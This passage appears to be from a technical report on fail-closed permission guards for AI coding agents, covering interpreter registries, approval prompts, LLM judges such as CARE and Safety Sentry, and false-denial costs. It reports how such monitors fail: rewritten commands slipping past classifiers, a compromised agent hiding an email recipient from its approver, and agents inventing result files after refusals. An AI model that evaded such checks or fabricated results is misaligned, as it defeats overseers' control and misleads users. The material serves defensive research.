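The company can't use the registry to decide whether to model JavaScript. Kirsch's software records each question it can't answer, so that people can see which additions would be useful. A guard could count undecided actions in the same way. In Li's tests on recorded tasks, ShellPlan held up 221 read-only commands, 68 of them because it had no entry for `nl`. An afternoon would probably be better spent writing a specification for `nl` than modelling JavaScript.

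### Code inside other code

One command can contain code in several languages. In `python3 -c "print(2 + 3)"`, the outer command is Bash, and the quoted text is a Python program that prints 5. A guard that models only Bash can detect that an interpreter will start, but not what the Python code will do. The SQL query above is also a program in one language inside a command in another.

The registry tells the guard which arguments contain code and which analyser to use. The guard can then proceed as follows:

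1. It finds the interpreter's entry and checks the fingerprint. If there is no matching entry, the verdict is "undecided".
2. It parses the code. If any part lies outside the modelled subset, the verdict is "undecided".
3. It calculates the possible effects and compares them with the policy.
4. If the code passes further code to another interpreter, it applies the same steps to that code.
5. It returns the highest-ranked verdict, as it does for a sequence of commands.

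The process ends because each embedded piece is shorter than the text around it, which is true only if the modelled subsets exclude code that a program builds or decodes while running. If a variable supplies the Python text in the example, the guard usually can't determine what Python will execute, so it should return "undecided". It should also return "undecided" if a modelled Bash command contains JavaScript, because a verdict on the Bash part doesn't cover the JavaScript.

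Some programs accept more than one language. A database client may accept its own commands as well as SQL, so a model of SQL alone doesn't cover everything the client accepts. The company's entry for `sqlite3` must therefore exclude the client's own commands unless somebody has modelled them too.

Scripts in files need the same treatment. Jing notes that a gate given only the command to start a script can check only the file name. In the experiment on a real machine, the gate read the script's text and checked it using the same working folder as the program that would run it, so relative paths such as `reports/june.csv` referred to the same files for both.

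Wrapper programs make the embedded command harder to find. Claude Code removes a fixed set of wrappers, such as `timeout`, before comparing a command with its rules. Anthropic warns that the set doesn't include development tools that run another command inside a prepared environment, so a rule that allows one of these tools also allows whatever command follows it. Anthropic recommends writing rules that name both the tool and the inner command. In a registry, the tool's entry would mark its remaining arguments as a command, and the guard would analyse them as one.

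Claude Code handles embedded actions differently in its Code Mode, where Claude writes a program that makes several tool calls. The classifier reviews the program once before it runs but doesn't review the calls individually. Deny and ask rules still apply to each call. Reviewing the whole program can reveal what the calls do together, but the classifier must infer what a call will do when its details depend on earlier results.

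### When the interpreter changes

In the example, the company's developers tested their Python model on version 3.13. An administrator then upgraded the machine to 3.14, which adds template strings, a new way of writing text that contains variables. If the model lists the constructs a program may use, a program with template strings is outside the subset and the result is "undecided". If the model lists only forbidden constructs, that program may pass even though nobody has considered template strings.

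A change in behaviour is harder to detect because the code looks the same. A function that only read files in one version might also save a temporary copy in the next. The analyser would then parse the program correctly but predict the wrong effects. Li's checks on ShellPlan's specifications have the same limit, since they covered only particular releases, such as git 2.43.0.

Jing's test software guards against this kind of drift. To check whether the tests detect faults, Jing made 50 deliberate changes to the gate's rules, each tied to a particular place in the source code. If the code is later edited, one of these changes might land in the wrong place and still produce a believable score. The software therefore stores a hash of the source code it was written for and won't run if the current code doesn't match.

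A registry can apply the same check to interpreters. After the upgrade, the fingerprint of `python3` no longer matches the entry, so the guard treats Python code as undecided until somebody tests the model on 3.14. The fingerprint must also cover the permitted modules, because an update can change a module without changing the interpreter's file.

The drawback is that even a small security update makes every Python script undecided. A company can shorten the delay by running the tests automatically before it installs the update. It could also accept a range of versions without testing each one, but that assumes none of them changes anything the model depends on.

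The company should keep its 3.13 entry as a record, but the guard shouldn't use it to approve code that will run on 3.14. He and Yu make the same distinction between storing a definition and allowing its use. Their system keeps old versions so that people can examine past decisions, while the current policy determines which versions may still apply.

The changeover also needs care, because the agent may have work in progress. He and Yu describe a staged switch for a part of their system that assigns names to locks, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. The system first stops accepting requests prepared under the old version, then waits for all the accepted ones to finish or fail, and only then activates the new version. For the company, this means letting approved Python scripts finish before replacing the interpreter. Otherwise, the guard could approve a script for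 one version and the machine could run it on another.

### Agreement without correctness

A registry can keep every allowlist consistent and still contain a mistake. Suppose the company's SQL model treats all queries that begin with `SELECT` as read-only, and the company moves to a database that lets such a query call a function that changes data. If the company copies the old subset into the new entry, the allowlist will match the registry and the guard will approve a query that changes the sales records. Generating the list from the registry would spread the error to every machine that uses the list.

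A matching interpreter fingerprint confirms that the developers tested this file, but not that their model describes it correctly. Similarly, Kirsch's software uses a fixed version of a C compiler and can confirm that it produces the same output every time, but Kirsch grades that step only as "reproducible" because repeating a translation doesn't show that it preserved the program's meaning.

Kirsch explicitly assumes that each model of a language is correct and tests this assumption against independent implementations. For two families of processors, the registry has two translations of the machine code, one based on the written manual and the other on a formal specification. If they disagree about a program, at least one is wrong. Agreement is stronger evidence than either translation alone, though both could contain the same mistake.

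A guard's developers can use a similar test. They run sample programs in isolation, record the effects, and check that the analyser predicted all of them. If the analyser missed an effect, the developers should withdraw the entry, whereas extra predicted effects can cause only false denials. Passing the tests doesn't prove that the model covers every program in the subset, so the choice of samples matters, and it helps if someone other than the model's author chooses them.

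## What should happen to an undecided action?

Even a guard with a large registry will leave some of an agent's requests undecided. The software can then refuse the action, ask a person or a second model, run the action in a sandbox, or return a reason so that the agent can rewrite the call. Products often combine these responses, but each response keeps the whole system fail-closed only under certain conditions.

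| Response | The system still fails closed if |
|---|---|
| Refuse | the agent has no unguarded route to the same effect |
| Ask a person | silence counts as "no" and the person rejects what the policy forbids |
| Ask a second model | errors and doubtful answers count as "no" and the model approves nothing forbidden |
| Run in a sandbox | the sandbox prevents every effect that the policy forbids |
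| Return a reason | the guard judges the rewritten call from scratch |

Refusing the action is the simplest response, and the only harm is lost work. A refusal that includes a reason gives the agent a chance to recover. In auto mode, Claude Code returns a denial to Claude with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the model and turns to the user. If no user is present, the software ends the process.

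A limit on retries matters more when the guard can mistakenly allow a forbidden action. If a sound analysis backs every "allow", the agent can safely retry any number of times. With a classifier that sometimes errs, each retry adds risk. Suppose the classifier misses each rewritten version of a forbidden action with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The chance that at least one version gets through is about 14% after three attempts (1 − 0.95³) and about 64% after twenty.

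A sandbox lets the undecided action run, so the harm it can do depends on the sandbox's limits. Jing ran 65 test scripts, 25 of which had harmful effects when nothing stopped them. Eight of the 25 effects still occurred under AppArmor, a Linux system for confining programs, with a profile based on the gate's policy. One reason is that a profile that lets a program write to a folder cannot stop it from destroying what is there. Sandboxes also take work to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability. Anthropic notes that any task needing the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

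### What does a 93% approval rate mean?

The 93% approval rate that Chen and Lin cite comes from Anthropic, which published it in March 2026 for Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

Neither figure measures how many dangerous actions people approve. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 3% of prompts are for actions the user should reject, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of prompts. A reviewer who rejects 3% at random has the same approval rate but lets nearly all the dangerous actions through. Telling the two apart requires testing them with commands known to be dangerous.

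Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers rejected only six that it missed. In 110 cases, neither stopped the command.

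Fatigue explains part of this. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But most testers missed the command even early on, before they had much time to tire. Perhaps they never read such prompts closely, or didn't understand what they read.

The testers were also working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result when it was making auto mode the default. Developers guarding their own files may do better. They do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they don't accept everything. (A developer can dislike a plan without thinking it dangerous, of course.)

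Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the guard off. According to the same post, 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode.

A guard that asks about everything it can't analyse could easily produce this result. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes a prototype that marks such commands as uninspectable and sends them to a person. It marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of ordinary command use this way. Trusting more programs would reduce the prompts, but the prototype already allowed 10.0% of 1,330 documented misuses of ordinary programs without a warning. All of those it allowed used a program it trusted.

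### Approving the exact action

A careful reviewer can still approve the wrong thing if the agent writes the description of the action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two conditions for an approval to protect anyone. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. They borrow the second condition from European payment rules, under which a customer's confirmation code is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

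In one test, a user asks a compromised agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent adds a hidden recipient and leaves that person out of its description of the action. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the action when they saw the agent's description, but all refused it when trusted software generated the description from the real tool call. Across the attacks in this part of the study, using the software's description raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests designed to resemble attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. The study had no human approvers, so it is unclear how much seeing the real action would help people.

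The software then has to tie the approval to what the reviewer saw. Weng's prototype does this with a hash of the exact action and refuses to run anything else under that approval. Jing's single-use approvals cover the contents, the operation, its full arguments, the paths, and the numbers the file system uses to identify each file.

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes. In four of the eight where they could check, an action could still be changed after it was approved. None of the seven runtimes they could test for flooding limited how many approval requests an agent could send during a run, so an agent could wear its reviewer down.

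Even an exact record of the command may be incomplete. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) discusses approvals that record the command a person started but omit the effects its tools trigger. For example, someone who approves a build command may not know which other programs the build will start. To address this, some products include a script in the approval or ask again when a trusted entry changes.

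### Checking again when the action runs

An undecided action may wait overnight for an answer, and the files may change in the meantime. Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, analyses this gap by treating permission as a property of an action *a* in a particular state *s* of the system. The failure has three steps:

1. The reviewer approves *a* in state *s*, where the policy permits it.
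2. Another process changes the state to *s*\*, where the policy forbids *a*.
3. The system runs *a* in *s*\* on the strength of the earlier approval.

In Fernandez's example, an agent may write to a file only while nobody has locked it, and another agent locks it between steps 1 and 3. A better policy wouldn't help, because the reviewer's decision was correct for the state at the time. A second check just before execution shortens the gap, but another agent can still lock the file between that check and the write.

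Fernandez proves that the system can guarantee that an action is permitted when it executes only if the check and the action form a single indivisible step. Database transactions and locks are ways of creating that step. The requirement still applies when a request is escalated. Whoever resolves it must judge it in the current state, and nothing may change between that judgement and the action. The proof assumes that other processes can interfere at any moment, so it doesn't apply where nothing else is running.

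Before running an action that a person has approved, the system can check whether the facts the person relied on have changed. If the arguments, files and contents still match the approval, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the system has to ask again. This is more practical than keeping a file locked all night while the person sleeps, or rerunning the guard's analysis, which may return "undecided" again. The comparison must still happen in the same step as the action, but that takes milliseconds.

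Browsers have the same problem over a shorter time. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines web pages that change after an agent has chosen where to click, so the click does something else. According to Rashidi, the flaw is common across ten open-source browser agents.

Instructions to the agent are a weak remedy. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes one countermeasure in which a language model rewrites the user's request so that the agent checks the state again when it acts. Rashidi reports that this and two other measures together reduced the rate of such flaws from 12% to 8%.

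### Asking a second model

A second model avoids the fatigue of human reviewers, but it also makes mistakes. In Claude Code's classifier, a fast filter checks every action that reaches the classifier, and a slower stage with written reasoning reviews only the actions the filter flags. Anthropic reported in March that the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

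The two rates move in opposite directions because the reviewer sees only flagged actions, so it can release them but cannot catch anything the filter missed. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

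CARE, a guard for shell commands published in July 2026, uses fixed rules first and a model second. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, begin by normalising the command, which means removing wrappers, simplifying quotation marks and decoding simple disguises without running anything. CARE then scores the result from 0 to 1 in four ways:

- **Meaning:** what kind of program the command starts, from read-only (0) to destructive (1).
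- **Path:** how sensitive the files are, and whether the command reads or writes them.
- **Pattern:** whether the command matches any of 139 rules, most of them drawn from public catalogues of attacks.
- **Structure:** whether the command is built in a risky way, such as by feeding text to an interpreter.

The total score is 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure. CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. If the score falls between these thresholds, CARE denies the command outright when one kind of evidence is strong enough by itself, such as any access to stored passwords or keys. It sends the remaining commands to an LLM judge, which is instructed to answer "dangerous" when in doubt. CARE also denies the command if it can't interpret the judge's reply.

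One harmless command in the paper copies a finished build to another machine. It scores 0.40 for meaning, because it uses the network, and 0.75 for pattern, because it matches a rule about transfers between machines. The other two scores are zero. The combined score is 0.345, just inside the middle band, and the judge allowed the command.

The main test used 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, of which 117 fell in the middle band. CARE denied 94 of these without consulting the judge. The judge reviewed the other 23, denied 20 and released three, all harmless. Overall, CARE stopped 75.91% of the dangerous commands. Releasing the three harmless commands reduced the share of safe commands blocked from 1.82% to 0.91%, while using the judge raised the average delay from 0.34 to 2.32 milliseconds. The paper's significance test confirms that an improvement of three commands could easily be due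 to chance.

The judge did much worse on 600 attack commands written by a language model. Without a guard, 74.83% of them ran successfully in an isolated container. CARE's fixed rules reduced this to 37.33%, but adding the judge raised it to 52.50%. Going by the percentages, the judge released 92 commands that the rules would have stopped, and 91 of them ran successfully. Liu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this happened because the same model wrote the attacks and judged them. They recommend the version without the judge where preventing harm matters most.

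### How CARE treats what it doesn't understand

If CARE cannot parse a command, it denies the command only when the text contains a word or symbol it classifies as high-risk. Other unparsed commands continue to the scoring stage. Liu and colleagues call this failing closed, but CARE does so for only some of the commands it cannot parse.

CARE treats unfamiliar programs similarly, giving them a score of 0.35 for meaning. With no other evidence, the total is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which is below the warning line, so the command runs without reaching the judge. CARE is partly fail-closed when a fault occurs, but mostly fail-open when it lacks information about a command.

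The paper's tests of other thresholds show roughly how changing this would affect detection and false denials. Lowering the warning line from 0.15 to 0.10 would put unknown programs in the middle band, along with simple network transfers, which score 0.12. With the judge switched off, so that CARE blocks everything in the band, the lower line raises detection of dangerous commands from 75.91% to 96.82%, but it also raises the share of safe commands blocked from 1.82% to 23.10%. The default setting avoids many false denials by treating an unknown program with no other warning signs as harmless.

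### Execute, ask or refuse

An action can be undecided because the guard cannot predict what it will do, or because its effects are clear but the guard cannot determine whether the user wants it. A person is well placed to settle whether the action is wanted, but may have less information than the guard about what it will do.

Safety Sentry is a small language model trained mainly for the second question (Chen, Hu and Wang, *SAFETY SENTRY*, 2026). It takes the user's task, the agent's earlier actions, the proposed action and any stored notes on the user's preferences, then chooses whether to execute the action, ask the user or refuse. The right choice for the same action can depend on the user, because a cautious user may want to confirm a routine change that another user has approved in advance.

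The model assigns a probability to each choice, *p*(execute), *p*(ask) and *p*(refuse). If "refuse" is at least as probable as each of the others, the guard refuses. Otherwise it calculates

*q* = *p*(execute) / (*p*(execute) + *p*(ask))

and executes the action if *q* reaches a threshold τ. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then *q* is 0.625. The guard asks the user at the paper's setting of τ = 0.68, but would execute the action at τ = 0.5. An operator can therefore choose how often the guard asks without retraining the model. Changing τ never turns a refusal into permission.

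On 1,436 test actions, Safety Sentry made the right choice 91.02% of the time. It asked about 5.05% of the actions it should have executed and executed 4.96% of those it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, was right 72.70% of the time, but it was not trained on the paper's labels. Two language models produced those labels, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. On an email service that was not in its training data, Safety Sentry's accuracy fell to 85.35%, compared with 80.81% for Opus 4.7, and it asked about 16.49% of the actions it should have executed.

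Safety Sentry offers "ask" as a separate answer, but this doesn't make it fail closed because, like Jev-Guard, it relies on a learned estimate, which can be wrong with high confidence about an unfamiliar action. A higher τ makes such errors less frequent but doesn't rule them out. Safety Sentry may be more useful after a guard that analyses effects, to decide which of the remaining questions a person should see.

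### Where the questions come from

Jing's 65 test scripts from the AppArmor comparison can also show where unnecessary questions come from. The policy called for denying 57 of the scripts, and the other eight were harmless. Jing's gate returns "ask" when it cannot decide, and the experiment compared rules for which verdicts should stop a script.

| Verdicts that stop a script | Scripts with harmful effects | Harmless scripts blocked (of 8) |
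|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0 |
| "Deny" | 0 | 0 |
| "Deny" and "ask" | 0 | 8 |
| "Deny" and "ask", after removing template text | 0 | 0 |

Jing traced the 532 "ask" verdicts and found that none concerned a real action. Comment lines, which have no effect when a script runs, accounted for 354, and template text that the test generator had wrapped around each action accounted for the other 178. The gate allowed 77 of the real actions and denied the other 54. The strict rule, which stops "ask" as well as "deny", had at first seemed to gain nothing and to block all the useful work. Once Jing removed the template text before the gate saw it, the strict rule blocked the same 57 scripts and none of the harmless ones.

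Jing nevertheless left the gate set to stop only "deny", because the software that calls the gate is supposed to remove such text. With that setting, the system fails open when the gate can't judge an action. The experiment can't measure how risky this is, because none of the real actions was undecided. If the caller does remove the text, the strict rule would have stopped nothing extra in this test, and it would also stop a real action that the gate couldn't judge.

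The text that the gate received caused the false alarms, and a more lenient policy or a more patient reviewer would not have fixed that text. Other guards raise false alarms for different reasons, such as ShellPlan's missing entry for `nl` or CARE's rule about transfers between machines.

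## How much legitimate work does failing closed refuse?

How much legitimate work a fail-closed guard refuses depends heavily on which commands the agent issues. Li ran one fixed version of ShellPlan on several collections of harmless commands. It stopped none of the 160 commands in one collection and all 108 in another. A false-denial rate is therefore specific to both the guard and the workload, and a customer whose agent works differently can get a very different rate from the one a vendor quotes.

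### Harmless commands in a prepared test

Li's fullest comparison covers ShellPlan and the eight vendors' checkers. It uses 161 commands that only read, which a read-only policy should allow, and 316 that do more, which it should stop.

| Guard | Read-only commands held up (of 161) | Other commands allowed (of 316) |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0 | 219 |
| Qwen Code | 3 | 53 |
| Roo Code | 4 | 12 |
| OpenCode | 4 | 48 |
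| Gemini CLI | 6 | 39 |
| ShellPlan | 12 | 0 |
| Continue | 18 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 28 | 2 |
| Codex | 37 | 2 |

(Cline's figures again come from its standard check, which doesn't apply the same policy.)

Five checkers held up fewer harmless commands than ShellPlan, but each allowed at least 12 commands that it should have stopped. Continue, Mistral Vibe and Codex held up more harmless commands than ShellPlan and also allowed more commands that they should have stopped. Checking arguments can reduce both kinds of error, because the guard can then distinguish a program's harmless uses from its other uses.

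ShellPlan's rate of 7.5% slightly understates how often it held up commands, because Li had removed 20 script fragments that cannot run by themselves and three commands whose options work only on macOS. With those included, ShellPlan held up 19 of 184 commands, or 10.3%.

### Commands that agents really issued

A prepared test reflects its author's idea of ordinary work, so recordings of other developers' agents better show what agents type. Li's 48 recordings show agents fixing real bugs from SWE-bench Verified. They contained 456 read-only steps, of which ShellPlan admitted 343 (75.2%) and Codex's checker admitted 73.0%.

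Another 12 recordings came from OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, and contained 108 read-only steps. ShellPlan admitted none of them because every command in those recordings begins with `cd`, which changes into the project's folder, and ShellPlan doesn't model changes of folder.

Li also tried 1,523 commands from NL2Bash, a collection that pairs shell commands with English descriptions. ShellPlan admitted 434 (28.5%). Some of the other 71.5% were correctly refused, because many shell commands change files and a read-only policy should stop those. Li doesn't report how many of the refused commands were harmless.

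Across both sets of recordings, ShellPlan held up 221 of the 564 read-only steps. `cd` accounted for 130 of these and the line-numbering program `nl` for 68, together 198, or 89.6%. If ShellPlan modelled both, and nothing else in those commands held them up, it would admit 541 read-only steps instead of 343, raising its coverage from 60.8% to 95.9%.

Adding `nl` would take much less work than adding `cd`. `nl` needs only one more specification like the one for `uniq`. `cd` changes where every later relative path leads, so the compiler would have to keep track of the current folder and use it when checking files, redirections and git settings. If a script changes folder only when an earlier command succeeds, the compiler would have to consider both possible folders. An easier first step might be to recognise a `cd` into the agent's current folder, since that changes nothing.

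Developers can count refusals to decide which program a guard should model next, but the counts will differ between agents. A developer who had seen only the SWE-bench recordings would have modeled `nl` first, which would not have reduced refusals for OpenHands. Each added program also needs a description that could be wrong, so adding a rarely used one may not be worth the risk.

Most of these refusals happened because the policy doesn't permit the program, not because ShellPlan describes arguments. Neither `cd` nor `nl` is among the 18 permitted programs, so a plain allowlist of those programs would also refuse both. On the recordings, ShellPlan admitted 348 commands, Codex 342, Gemini CLI 350 and Roo Code 353. Leaving aside git's refreshes of its index, each of the three vendor checkers admitted four commands that broke the policy, all of them edits made with `sed`, and ShellPlan admitted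 none. OpenCode admitted many more commands, 542, but 64 of those broke the policy. ShellPlan therefore refused about as much ordinary work as a short allowlist does.

### Refused commands and failed tasks

An agent can try another way after a refusal, so the number of refused commands overstates how much legitimate work is lost. Li's test with ten language models measured both refusals and lost work. Each model attempted six standard development tasks and four tasks written to call for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. After a refusal, the agents could retry or use a separate tool for reading files.

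| Models | Type of task | Completed without a guard | Completed with ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | Standard | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Six frontier models | Unsupported features | 24 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Four smaller models | Standard | 17 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Four smaller models | Unsupported features | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The smaller models fell from 33 of 40 tasks to 18. Eleven of the 15 lost tasks asked for unsupported features, so the drop reflects how these models cope with a refusal more than how often they would meet one. The loss of the other four, which were standard tasks, could be due to chance (p = 0.125).

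ShellPlan refused at least one command in 54 of the harmless runs, but the agents still completed the task in 36 of them. They changed their shell command in 38 of the 54 runs, and a rewritten command completed the task in 27. All 40 runs with unsupported features met a refusal and 25 of them succeeded, which leaves 14 standard runs with a refusal, of which 11 succeeded.

The agents in *LEANGUARD* recovered far less often. They later properly carried out 9.1% of the refused actions when the guard explained its refusals, and 5.5% when it didn't. The comparison with ShellPlan is rough because all 54 ShellPlan runs were legitimate work, while many of LeanGuard's refusals were correct.

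LeanGuard's results suggest that explaining refusals reduces the loss in task success. Bare refusals lowered task success by 3.8 percentage points, a drop that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007), while refusals with an explanation lowered it by 1.8 points. The two-point difference between them could be chance (p = 0.13). One small model, Qwen3.5-2B, attempted each refused action 1.9 times on average after bare refusals and 1.4 times after explanations.

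A badly delivered refusal can also lead an agent to invent a result. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), two Qwen models attempted six coding tasks each without permission to read the data they needed. With a software layer that changed how errors reached the model, the agents reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no result file. Without it, Qwen3-8B wrote a result file in two of its six runs and Qwen3-32B in three of six, and the contents had to be made up. The sample is small, but an invented result is worse for the user than a task that plainly failed, and a guard's log would record both as a successful block.

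### Exact commands make a poor allowlist

An operator could try to avoid modelling programs by permitting only commands that someone has already documented and reviewed. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Claude Sonnet 5 issued 144 commands while following the written instructions in 39 skills. Only two appeared word for word in the instructions, so an allowlist of documented commands would have stopped the other 142 (98.6%). An earlier run of the study found three matches among 93 commands.

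The agent repeatedly adapted the documented instructions it read. It checked that an installer was present before using it, added options, redirected output, and split one step into several. Most of these changes are sensible, and they are part of why people use an agent instead of a fixed script. A guard can permit variations that nobody wrote down in advance only if its rules describe commands by their parts.

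Pheo, the company behind the paper, makes a guard that sorts commands into 33 classes by their consequences. In another run with 53 skills, this guard interrupted the agent 170 times, or 3.2 times per skill. Ordinary shell commands caused 145 of the interruptions. An operator who let those commands run unattended would have been interrupted about once for every two skills.

Pheo's researchers also calculate how many approvals should come before a guard stops asking about a class of action. If the true rate of bad actions is ε, the chance that a person approves *N* actions in a row without finding a problem is (1 − ε)^*N*. To rule out a rate of 5% with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05, which takes 59 approvals. At that confidence, ten clean approvals, the default in Pheo's product, cannot rule out a rate of 25.9%.

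If every rejection resets the count, getting 59 approvals in a row takes 392 approval requests on average when 5% of actions are bad. The calculation also assumes that actions are independent, but an agent's repeated actions on one project aren't. Gathering enough evidence to relax a fail-closed guard is therefore slow, at least for actions that happen less than once a day.

### What agents do when they run into restrictions

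Davidovich and colleagues showed how operating-system restrictions can block legitimate work by testing twelve coding agents at three levels of access. Each agent attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, three times at each level. The agent had full administrator rights at the first level and ran as an ordinary user at the second. The third level also made most of the file system read-only and blocked every internet domain outside a fixed list of about 205. The agents received no warning and learned of each limit from an ordinary error message.

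The strictest policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of the drop came from timeouts, which rose from 12.0% to 16.4% of runs, and wrong solutions, which rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. The share of runs in which the agent gave up early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%.

Much of the burden of failing closed is therefore extra time and money. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost per task rose by 167.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost per task rose by only 16.0%, while its success rate fell by 18.0 points. When the researchers ran two tasks 100 times each under the strictest policy and read the records, they traced nearly all the extra cost to workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code. On one of those tasks, the success rate barely changed but the median cost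 almost tripled.

An operator can predict much of this loss before running an agent. For 50 of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution still worked under the strictest policy, and the agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For 32 others, the researchers had to write a new solution, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could likewise run its own routine procedures under the proposed policy to see which ones break.

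Some of the apparent losses were grading errors. In one task, all 36 runs failed under the strictest policy because the test checked for a tool in a folder where the agents could no longer write. Many of the agents had installed it elsewhere. Once Davidovich and colleagues corrected the test, 80.6% of the runs passed.

### Blocks that come from a broken guard

A guard that fails closed on a fault can look excellent even when it barely works. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that exposes such guards. Each of its 50 scenarios pairs one fixed operation, such as a refund of a certain amount, with four sets of evidence, only two of which authorise it. A guard that always gives the same answer is therefore right half the time. Three security experts independently labelled all 200 cases and agreed unanimously on 186.

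The researchers used 160 of the cases to test models as guards. In one version, Qwen3.5-9B had to return its decision, findings and evidence in a set format. The guard blocked the operation in 125 of the 160 cases because it couldn't parse the model's reply. None of the 80 forbidden operations ran, although the model had correctly refused only 22 of them. Only 10 of the 80 lawful operations went ahead.

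Forcing the output into the required format made every reply readable. There were still no forbidden operations, and the number of lawful ones rose to 71. The number of blocked attacks was the same before and after the repair, so somebody who watched only that number would never have noticed the fault. (The perfect record didn't last. In three repeat runs with some randomness in the model's answers, the repaired guard permitted six, zero and three forbidden operations.)

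A change to the guard can also break some lawful operations even when the total completed goes up. Compared with a version that asked for only a decision, the repaired guard completed 13 more lawful operations but refused two that had worked before, a refund and an update to a patient's care plan. Jing and colleagues recommend choosing a set of lawful requests in advance and rejecting any change to the guard that breaks one of them.

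Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, build the same requirement into a score. They pair a prohibited use of some information with an authorised use that the task needs. The score is (1 − *D*) × *A*, where *D* is 1 if the prohibited use goes ahead and *A* is 1 if the authorised use succeeds. Refusing everything and permitting everything therefore both score zero. A guard that judged only the category of the information usually withheld what it should, but scored zero because it also withheld the authorised item. Identifying the particular item and its permission, and enforcing the decision in ordinary software, raised the score to about 99%.

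### Comparing the expected costs

Whether the refusals are worth it depends on five quantities:

- *h*, the share of proposed actions that are harmful
- *m*, the miss rate, or share of harmful actions that the guard permits
- *f*, the false-denial rate, or share of legitimate actions that it holds up
- *L*, the loss when a harmful action runs
- *W*, the cost of holding up a legitimate action

The average cost per action is then

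*h* × *m* × *L* + (1 − *h*) × *f* × *W*.

A blocklist usually has a high *m* and a low *f*, and a fail-closed guard the reverse. The two designs cost the same when

*h* / (1 − *h*) = (*f*₂ − *f*₁) × *W* / ((*m*₁ − *m*₂) × *L*),

where 1 stands for the blocklist and 2 for the fail-closed guard. If harmful actions are more common than that, the fail-closed guard is cheaper.

Some of the numbers come from Li's results. In one configuration, OpenCode permitted everything except ten forbidden programs, making it a pure blocklist. It let through 36.4% of 968 attack commands, so *m*₁ is 0.364. Assuming it never holds up legitimate work, *f*₁ is zero. ShellPlan let through none of those attack commands and held up 7.5% of the harmless commands in the prepared test, so *m*₂ is zero and *f*₂ is 0.075. The assumed costs are $5,000 for a harmful action and $2 for a false denial, which pays for a minute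 or two of a developer's attention.

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the blocklist costs 0.001 × 0.364 × $5,000 = $1.82 per action, and the fail-closed guard costs about $0.15. If one in 100,000 is harmful, the blocklist costs about $0.02 per action, and the fail-closed guard still costs about $0.15. The two cost the same when about one action in 12,200 is harmful.

That point moves with the workload:

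| Harmless commands | Share held up by ShellPlan | Break-even share of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared test | 7.5% | 1 in 12,200 |
| SWE-bench recordings | 24.8% | 1 in 3,700 |
| OpenHands recordings | 100% | 1 in 900 |

The formula stops being useful in the last row, where the guard holds up every command. The agent can't work, and no developer would pay $2 for each step. *W* also varies, and may be a fraction of a cent when the agent rewrites the command itself but far more when it has to wait for a person.

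The same arithmetic applies to adding a second reviewer. Jing and colleagues tested models on 1,215 requests (767 lawful, 448 forbidden) from public examples for two access-control systems. Qwen3.5-27B approved 757 of the lawful requests and one forbidden request. Requiring OpenAI's Safeguard model to agree prevented the one wrong approval, but it also caused 171 of those 757 lawful requests to be refused. The second reviewer is therefore worth adding only if a wrong approval does more than 171 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

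Over a third of the requests in that test were forbidden. If only 1% were, and the error rates stayed the same, the ratio would have to exceed about 9,900. This estimate depends on a single wrong approval, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Reviewers also differ a great deal. Adding Qwen3.5-27B after the weaker Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and lost only eight lawful approvals.

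### Why an adversary upsets the calculation

An attacker can change both *h* and *m*, which the formula treats as fixed properties of a workload.

An operator can estimate *h* from past actions only if future ones resemble them. An agent may propose nothing harmful for a year, then propose dozens of harmful actions in an hour after reading a file with planted instructions. *h* also depends on the guard, since attackers have more reason to target an agent whose guard they know how to bypass.

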